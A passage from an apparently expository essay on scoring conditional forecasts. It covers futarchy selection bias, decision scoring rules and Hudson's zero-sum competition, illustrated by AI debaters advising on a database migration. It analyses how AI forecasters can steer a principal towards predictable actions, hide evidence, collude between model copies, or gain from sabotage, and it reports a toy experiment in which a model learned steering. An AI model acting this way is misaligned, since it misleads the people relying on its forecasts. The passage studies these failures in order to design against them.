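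Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each moment when someone might decide, and including waiting for more information among the options. In the database case, the debaters at noon would forecast a 0.5 chance of success for committing to tonight, 0.25 for committing to the weekend, and 0.625 for deciding after the supplier's message. The last figure combines a 1/4 chance of certain success with a 3/4 chance of falling back on tonight's 0.5. So the company should wait for the message. The earlier pair of forecasts did not show this.

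More generally, Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't reflect. He recommends letting the market decide directly, or letting insiders trade so that the prices reflect what they know. He also wants the decision to follow a short, announced period of trading. In a debate, the company could tell both debaters everything it knows and act on their final forecasts immediately. This takes very little effort and would have prevented the mistake at noon.

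Some of the problem remains if the debaters have private evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob submit their final forecasts at the same time, and only Bob has talked to the supplier. Alice knows the agent will probably wait only if Bob's evidence is good, so her honest forecast for the weekend, given that the agent waits, is higher than 0.25.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, argues that this effect is common even when the market itself decides. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. A market would approve the statue only if traders as a group thought the economy was strong, so the economy will probably do well in the cases where the market approves. Traders therefore pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and the market approves the statue. Similarly,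 a market might reject a useful bailout because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming.

The essay accepts that the bias shrinks as traders learn more about the economy, because they then learn little from the decision. So Hanson and his critics largely agree on how the bias arises, but disagree about how often it is large enough to reverse a decision. Hanson constructs an example in which it reverses a decision about dismissing a chief executive, but he thinks such reversals are rare. A reader's reply to Dynomight adds that traders can overbid most safely when the market is unlikely to choose the action, since a trader whose own bid tips the decision can't count on a refund.

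There is very little evidence from real organisations. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites internal markets at Ford in the mid-2000s, where employees bet on how much customers would like new car features if the company tested them. Traders greatly overvalued features with low and middling prices. The essay suggests they assumed any feature worth testing had some merit. But Ford may have cancelled contracts on features it never showed to customers, and it ended the original design partway through, so the prices could have been wrong for other reasons. The coin markets show that traders respond to selection, but Dynomight designed the example to produce this effect.

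### When randomising removes the bias

Choosing the action at random removes selection bias if nothing that affects the outcome can influence the random choice. Suppose the company decides by coin toss one time in ten and otherwise follows the supplier's news. A quarter of the weekend migrations chosen by coin toss succeed, which is the correct rate. The rate among all weekend migrations is 86 percent, because most of them still follow good news. The company therefore has to record which decisions it made by coin toss and score the forecasts on those alone.

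The company could also use every migration and divide each score by the probability of the action, as Chen and colleagues do, but that probability must be conditional on everything the company knew when it decided. With the same coin, the agent waits 95 percent of the time after good news and 5 percent after bad news. Dividing by those figures gives the correct 0.25. Dividing instead by the overall share of cases in which the agent waits, 27.5 percent, leaves the 86 percent unchanged.

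To make randomising less harmful, Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise adopt, since cancelling a good change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but not of what happens with it. A reader asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. The figures above suggest that it would, because ordinary rejections would otherwise outnumber the random ones.

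Critics also object that when bets settle only on random decisions, a bidder can profit by manipulating the market. The essay on the bronze bull gives the example of a company, Pork, Inc., that wants a government contract. In 1 percent of cases, a coin toss picks the bidder and bets settle. In the other 99 percent, traders get their money back, and officials choose the bidder with the higher market price about 80 percent of the time. Pork can raise its price by betting on itself, and it loses that money only if the coin toss selects it, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. It can therefore risk about 160 times the value of the government contract and still come out ahead.

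That calculation depends on the refunds. In Wang and Pfeiffer's design, traders pay for every contract and receive a payout divided by the action's probability, so each dollar that Pork overpays costs it a dollar on average. Pork would then spend at most about 0.8 times the contract's value, and better-informed traders would collect its losses. Scaling makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because Pork still wants the contract. The essay's claim that no payout structure can both reveal causal effects and let anyone act on them is too strong. Chen and colleagues' scheme does both, but only for forecasters with no stake in the choice, and it sometimes takes the worse action.

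### Records of similar actions

A company that won't gamble with an important database can look at what happened to others. In the logs described earlier, 20 of 40 migrations on weeknights ran cleanly to the end of the month, and so did 10 of 40 at weekends. This looks like strong support for migrating tonight, but it depends on how the engineers chose the night. Suppose they saved most of the large databases for weekends, with these results:

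| | Weeknight | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Large databases | 0 of 8 clean | 4 of 32 clean |
| Small databases | 20 of 32 clean | 6 of 8 clean |
| All | 20 of 40 clean | 10 of 40 clean |

Weekend migrations did better by 12.5 percentage points for both sizes. Their overall record is worse only because the engineers scheduled the harder migrations for weekends.

Debaters can expose this kind of error because the logs are available tonight. If Alice cites the totals, Bob can point out the sizes, and the judge can check both in the logs. But Bob can correct only for what the logs record. If the engineers postponed a migration whenever something felt wrong and never wrote it down, nobody can separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of whatever worried them. And if the company has always waited after good news from the supplier and never after bad news, the logs contain no weekend migrations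 after bad news, and no statistical adjustment can supply them.

If the company assigned the nights at random, both kinds of database would be spread evenly across them on average, as would everything the engineers failed to record. The results would then limit what a debater can claim about the rejected action. With 40 such weekend migrations and a true success rate of 0.25, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.07. That is precise enough to discredit Bob if he claims a rate of 0.9 for similar databases, but not if he claims 0.3.

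Even perfect records of this kind give only an average over past databases, so they cannot show whether this database would have survived a weekend migration. A company can still choose actions at random for its least important databases, where a failure wastes an hour, and score the debaters on those. It then has to decide whether the results apply to the database it cares about, and Alice and Bob can debate that using evidence the judge can check.

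## Scoring forecasts without trying worse actions at random

A company that refuses to choose actions at random can instead change how it pays for forecasts. The Brier score rewards predictable outcomes, so a forecaster gains 0.0625 by steering the agent towards the weekend. The company can outweigh this reward by also paying the forecaster a share of the result, cancel it by making two forecasters compete, or estimate it from repeated outcomes and subtract it.

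### Paying a share of the result

Suppose the company pays an adviser $1 if the migration succeeds and nothing if it fails. The adviser expects 50 cents from migrating tonight and 25 cents from waiting, so it recommends migrating tonight. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payment rules give an adviser no reason to recommend a worse action. All of these rules amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in its client's project.

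With a fixed share, the company learns which action is better but not how likely it is to succeed. The company can learn the chance of success by selling shares at a rising price. Suppose a whole share pays $1 on success, and the price per share rises steadily from zero to $1 as the adviser buys up to one share. An adviser that recommends tonight keeps buying until the price reaches 50 cents, which is what a share is worth to it. It then holds half a share, so the company can infer a 0.5 chance of success. The adviser has paid 12.5 cents for a half share worth 25 cents on average, so it expects a profit of 12.5 cents. If it recommended the weekend, it would buy a quarter of a share and expect a profit of only about 3 cents.

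With two outcomes, twice the adviser's profit under this scheme equals its Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the migration succeeds. Shi and colleagues use the same bonus to remove the motive for sabotage. Without it, a Brier score is equivalent to holding 2r − 1 shares, where r is the forecast, and paying a fixed fee. A forecaster who reports 0.25 therefore holds minus half a share and does better if the migration fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result rules out such short-selling, since an adviser who profits from failure may recommend an action it expects to fail.

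The company can learn little else this way. Suppose a successful migration is worth $1,000, a harmless failure is worth nothing, and losing the data costs $9,000. The adviser might believe either of these forecasts for tonight:

| | Success | Harmless failure | Data loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 51.8% | 48% | 0.2% | $500 |
| Forecast 2 | 59% | 40% | 1% | $500 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment rule never rewards a bad recommendation, an adviser who believes one of these forecasts expects the same payment for reporting the other. So the company can learn the expected value, but it can't reward the adviser for telling the truth about data loss. Such a reward would give the adviser a reason to recommend whichever action had the most predictable results. In their example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and a bad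 action always leads to a bad outcome. With ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecaster would get a quadratic score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

The approach extends to several advisers with different private evidence. Each reports its evidence and says what it would recommend for every report the others might make. The company combines the reports, acts, and pays each adviser by a share-based rule. Honest reporting is an equilibrium however the evidence is distributed. But unlike a prediction market, the company cannot in general pay advisers according to how far they change its mind. An adviser whose evidence turns out to be useless also still expects a positive reward.

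If Alice and Bob both held shares, they would want the same action, and Bob would have a reason to point out any mistake by Alice that might lead to the wrong choice. But a good outcome would reward both of them even if only one had argued well.

All of this depends on measuring the result the company cares about. If the log records only whether the server answers test queries, an adviser with shares will prefer a migration that loses old invoices but passes those queries over one that keeps the invoices but fails a few. Hudson similarly objects that people often struggle to specify what they value, and adds that an outcome may change what the principal wants or affect its ability to report honestly.

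### A small bonus for accuracy

A flat share gives the adviser no reason to state an accurate probability for the action it recommends. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus. The adviser receives

(value of the outcome) + w × (accuracy score for the action taken)

where both the value and the accuracy score lie between 0 and 1. The weight w must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. The bonus can then never make up for recommending a worse action.

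In the database example, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the accuracy score is 1 minus the squared error. The two actions differ by 0.25 in expected value, so a weight of 0.2 on the accuracy score is small enough. An honest adviser expects a total score of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If it understates tonight's chance so that the agent waits, it expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125.

The principal has to know a lower bound on the difference between the actions, but doesn't need to know which one is better. Boeken and colleagues suggest this is realistic for high-risk, high-reward choices, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. In the database case, the company doesn't need to know the difference, because with only two outcomes and this accuracy score, the honest payment rises with the chance of success for any weight up to 1.

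The condition matters when there are more outcomes. Suppose waiting would certainly lead to a month of slow service, which the company values at 0.46, while migrating tonight still has a 0.5 chance each of full success and failure. If the accuracy score uses half the sum of the squared errors, an honest adviser expects 0.65 from tonight and 0.46 + 0.2 = 0.66 from waiting. The bonus now rewards the adviser for recommending the worse action, because the expected values differ by only 0.04. So the bonus doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers advisers who believe two actions are almost equally good.

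### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's method, zero-sum scoring, does not require the company to put a value on each outcome. Each debater receives its own accuracy score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others:

S_i = s(p_i, outcome) − (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ s(p_j, outcome), summed over all j other than i

Here n is the number of debaters, p_i is debater i's forecast for the action taken, and s is any strictly proper score that treats all outcomes alike. With two debaters and the Brier score, Alice expects to receive Bob's squared error minus her own. The uncertainty of the event lowers both scores equally, so it cancels out. If both debaters are honest about tonight and the weekend, each expects 0 whether the agent migrates tonight or waits, so neither gains by steering it towards the action whose outcome is easier to predict.

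The company also needs a rule for handling disagreements. In Hudson's main version, the company believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. If Alice says 0.2 for tonight and Bob says 0.5, the company uses 0.5, so a single pessimist can't keep it from trying an action.

Hudson's proof assumes that both debaters know the true probabilities. In any equilibrium, each debater's expected score is 0, because a debater with a lower expected score could copy the other's forecasts and get 0. So a set of forecasts cannot be an equilibrium if either debater could raise its expected score above 0 by changing its own forecasts.

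Suppose both debaters overstate the weekend's chance at 0.6, and the agent waits. If Alice changes her forecast to the true 0.25, the company still believes Bob's 0.6 and waits, and Alice expects to gain (0.6 − 0.25)² = 0.1225. Suppose instead that both say 0.2 for tonight and 0.25 for the weekend, so the agent again waits. If either debater changes the forecast for tonight to the true 0.5, the agent migrates tonight and that debater expects to gain (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The only equilibria left are those in which the agent migrates tonight and both debaters say 0.5 for tonight.

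Debaters have less incentive to forecast the rejected action honestly, since they gain nothing by either lying or being honest about the weekend. Hudson points out that a very bad forecast can still be exploited, because the other debater can make the agent take that action and then score better on it. In the database case, Alice cannot do this under the Brier score. To make the agent wait, she must say more than 0.5 for the weekend, so her squared error is more than 0.0625, while Bob's is only 0.0625 even if he says 0. Under the logarithmic score, she can do better than Bob if his weekend forecast is below about 0.08. But that score has no lower limit, which *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) considers a drawback when the score is used to pay people.

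The company could get honest forecasts for every action by always taking an action on which the debaters disagree, if there is one. Hudson proves that this works when both debaters know the exact chances, but warns that tiny errors would make the choice effectively random. Some randomising is a more practical way to check rejected actions. With competing debaters, the company only has to randomise among the actions it would be willing to take at random if it knew the true chances. Unlike under Chen and colleagues' method, it never has to give a disastrous action any chance of being taken.

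Competition also works for long lists of actions. The company can split 1,024 migration plans into two halves, ask what will happen if it continues the search in each half, keep the better half and repeat. This finds the best plan in ten comparisons. The company can also find it in one comparison, by asking a separately scored forecaster which plan the search would select and comparing that plan with all the others together.

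Hudson also proves that every rule with these guarantees must be zero-sum if it treats all actions, outcomes and debaters alike. The proof doesn't apply to shares in the result because they treat success and failure differently. Hudson infers that developers are very unlikely to create these incentives for honesty by accident.

### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised network set the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences believed the more favourable forecast and usually took the action that looked best. The training deliberately let the forecasting model learn how its forecasts affected the principal's choice, so it could steer that choice from the start.

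Without competition, the model became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's results kept improving.

The competing forecasts came from the same model. In one version, the model competed against an identical copy. The two scores always cancelled, but training adjusted only the model's forecast and held the copy's fixed, so the model still learned. The other version switched off random parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts.

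Hudson then tried to remove steering from a model that had already learned it. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as training the model as if its forecasts had no effect on the choice. Competition between two different forecasts removed the steering faster, left the model more accurate and gave the principal better results. Hudson speculates that this version led the principal to take a wider range of actions during training. The findings held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more forecasters.

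The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the honest solution in a small problem. It is weaker evidence about a company that always takes the action with the best forecast, because the principal in the main experiment gave every action some chance of being chosen. In another check, Hudson limited the principal to the better half of the actions and saw no major change. The models also exchanged no arguments, and their evidence differed only because of the random switching.

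### Unequal information and collusion

Real debaters will not know the true chances, and one may know something the other does not. Suppose both correctly forecast a 0.5 chance of success for migrating tonight, but Bob honestly forecasts 0.6 for the weekend. Alice knows from the supplier that the weekend chance is 0.25. The company believes the higher forecast and waits, and Alice expects to gain 0.1225 from Bob's mistake. If she told him what the supplier said, he would correct his forecast, the agent would migrate tonight, and she would expect to gain 0. So she keeps quiet, and the company's chance of success is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

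Averaging the forecasts would give honest debaters a better result here, since the weekend's average of 0.425 is below 0.5. But Alice can then lower tonight's average to 0.25 by reporting 0. The agent waits, so nobody tests her lie, and she again expects 0.1225. Hudson proves that averaging works for two equally informed debaters if the principal cares about expected value. With more debaters, it can fail even when they all know the truth. If six of them report 0 for tonight and 0.25 for the weekend, one honest debater cannot move the averages enough to change the choice.

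Believing the higher forecast also leads to overestimates. Suppose the debaters' forecasts for an action are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher of the two forecasts then overstates the chance by about 0.056 on average. The company will tend to choose actions that one debater has overrated, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

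Two copies of one model with the same files have nearly equal information, and Hudson considers the assumption of equal information less worrying when both forecasters are part of one model. But the copies will also share their mistakes. If the model's estimate for tonight's migration is too low, at 0.2, both copies forecast 0.2, the agent waits, and both score 0, without either copy detecting that it could gain by forecasting 0.5.

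Collusion is a separate danger. The scores always add up to zero, so the debaters can't raise their total by working together, but they may have another reason to cooperate. If both wanted the company to wait, they could both say 0 for tonight without either losing points. One of them could expect to gain 0.25 by breaking the agreement, but two copies of one model might each expect the other to keep it.

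Competition also fails to prevent sabotage. If Alice gives a 0.5 probability of success tonight and Bob gives 0.4, Bob's score is 0.2 higher after an outage than after a success, so he has a motive to cause an outage. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's terms, he has sold the project short. This motive disappears when the forecasts agree, but real forecasts will often differ.

### Competition or a division of labour

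In an online discussion of an early version of Hudson's method, a commenter asked what it gained over a simpler arrangement with two advisers, Alice and Bob. Alice recommends an action, and the company pays her a share of the result. Bob forecasts the outcome of that action, and the company pays him according to a proper scoring rule. The agent follows Alice's recommendation whatever Bob says, so Bob cannot influence which action it takes. Both have a reason to be honest even if they know different things.

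The reply was that with competition, the company can reward a forecaster without specifying what it values. The commenter answered that shares don't require much specification either, because the company only has to value the one outcome that occurs. With competing forecasts, it has to compare whole sets of possible outcomes in advance. Those sets can be enormous, and a forecaster might find it easier to mislead people about them than about a single result they can inspect. A defender of competition can reply that people choose more safely when they can see what an action might lead to.

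The commenter conceded that competing forecasters have one advantage over shares. Shares make Alice maximise an average, which a principal may not want. For example, a company might refuse any migration with more than a 1 percent chance of losing data, however large the expected benefit. Competing forecasters can serve such a company because it sees the forecasts for each outcome and applies its own rule.

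Success is easy to record for the database, so dividing the work between Alice and Bob looks like the better choice. It doesn't require assuming that both know the same things, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Competition is more attractive when the company can tell which forecast it prefers but can't measure the result numerically.

### Paying for closeness to the true frequency

With one forecaster and no measure of value, the company can still remove the reward for predictability if it sees several outcomes of the same action. Boeken and colleagues estimate the uncertainty term in the Brier loss, p(1 − p), from the outcomes and subtract it. If the agent takes an action n times, a share m of those migrations succeed and the forecast was r, the penalty is

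(m − r)² − m(1 − m) / (n − 1)

The table shows how this works when the agent migrates two similar databases tonight, each with a 0.5 chance of success.

| Result | Probability | Penalty for saying 0.5 | Penalty for saying 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| One succeeds | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Both fail | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.09 |

An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0, and a forecaster who says 0.2 expects exactly its squared error, 0.09. An honest forecaster also expects 0 for the weekend, so this method removes the reward for steering the agent towards the easier question. It doesn't penalise steering, though. A forecaster who says 0.2 for tonight and 0.25 for the weekend makes the agent wait and still expects 0, so the method works best when nobody has another reason to prefer one action.

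Unlike dividing the scores by the probability of each action, Boeken and colleagues' method doesn't require the company to know those probabilities. But it needs at least two outcomes of every action taken, because with only one the formula divides by zero. The company therefore can't use the method for a single important database, but it could ask for one forecast covering a group of similar databases and draw several from the group at random.

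The outcomes also have to be independent. If one power cut determines the outcome for both databases, m is always 0 or 1, so the subtracted term is always 0 and the penalty is an ordinary Brier loss. The forecaster then again prefers whichever action is easier to predict.

When two debaters compete, the uncertainty also cancels with a single outcome, because subtracting Bob's score from Alice's removes it without anyone having to estimate it. Boeken and colleagues' method instead compares a forecast with what happened, so it doesn't require an equally informed opponent.

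### Winning the argument and being right

An accuracy contest and a debate in which the judge picks a winner are both zero-sum games. Alice can win the debate by making the judge believe her, but she can win the accuracy contest only if her forecast for the action taken has a smaller error than Bob's.

A company might want to pay debaters for accuracy and add a bonus for the one whose action it takes. Suppose Alice argues for tonight, Bob argues for the weekend, and the company believes the higher forecast for each action. If both are honest, the agent migrates tonight and Bob gets 0. If Bob instead forecasts slightly more for the weekend than the 0.5 forecast for tonight, the agent waits. Alice's honest forecast of 0.25 for the weekend then scores better on average than his, and he expects to lose about (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. Any bonus above 0.0625 makes lying profitable for him. If the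 company also takes the same amount from the loser, a bonus above 0.03125 is enough.

The risk of a lie is greatest when the actions have similar chances of success. If the weekend's chance were 0.45, Bob would need to overstate it by only 0.05, and a bonus of 0.0025 would offset the penalty. But this lie would do less harm, because it would lower the chance of success by 0.05 instead of 0.25.

If the company averages the forecasts, Bob can lie with almost no penalty. Suppose he says 0 for tonight and 0.26 for the weekend. With Alice's honest forecasts, the averages are 0.25 and 0.255, so the agent waits. The company never tests his claim about tonight, and his small exaggeration about the weekend worsens his score by only 0.0001. A company that averages forecasts therefore can't safely offer even a tiny bonus for winning.

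A judge's verdict causes the same trouble if it earns a reward and influences the choice of action.

### A debate that pays only for accuracy

The company can keep the argument and drop the reward for winning it. One way to arrange this is as follows.

1. The company words a forecast question for each action and gives Alice and Bob the same files.
2. Each submits sealed forecasts for both actions, and the company opens them together.
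3. Alice and Bob argue about the points on which their forecasts differ most. The judge checks their evidence and tells both of them which claims failed, but names no winner.
4. Each submits sealed final forecasts for both actions.
5. A program takes the higher final forecast for each action and selects the action with the highest one.
6. A separate AI system, which neither debater can influence, carries out the action. An outside firm declares the outcome.
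7. Each debater receives its Brier score for that action minus the other's.

Suppose Alice starts with a forecast of 0.7 for migrating tonight and Bob with 0.5. Bob shows that the tests covered only a tenth of the data, the judge confirms it, and Alice lowers her final forecast to 0.5. The agent migrates tonight, and both receive 0 whether the migration succeeds or fails. The company has a better forecast and knows the reason for it.

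But Bob would have done better to say nothing, because he would have expected to gain 0.04 if Alice had kept her 0.7. Rewarding relative accuracy gives each debater a reason not to correct the other's mistakes, as happens in forecasting tournaments. Giving both the same files reduces how much either can hide, though one may still notice something the other has missed.

The company could score the first forecasts instead of the final ones, so that correcting an opponent would not lower a debater's own score. But the debaters would then have no reason to make their final forecasts accurate, and the agent acts on those. The company could instead add an equal share of the result to both debaters' accuracy scores. In the earlier example, Alice gained 0.1225 by hiding the supplier's news, which halved the company's chance of success. Adding more than 0.49 to each debater's score for a success would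 give her a reason to reveal the news. It would not make Bob correct Alice's 0.7, because that mistake doesn't change the choice of action. The company would also have to measure the value of the result again.

Only parts of this arrangement have experimental support. Hudson's toy experiment combined conditional forecasts, a choice based on them, and zero-sum scores, but it didn't include language models or arguments. The forecasting experiments with language models used either one forecaster or several that cooperated. None of these experiments shows whether opponents rewarded only for accuracy will share useful evidence, whether a judge can make them share it, or whether believing the higher forecast works when both forecasters make large errors.

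Past migrations can't fully answer these questions, because the company had already chosen the action before the debaters made their forecasts. The company could run a better test on disposable copies of a database. It would use the debaters' forecasts to choose an action, take that action on one copy, and take the rejected action on another. It would score the debaters only on the chosen action and hide the result of the rejected one from them. It would then use the hidden result to check whether they had lied about the action they expected nobody to test.
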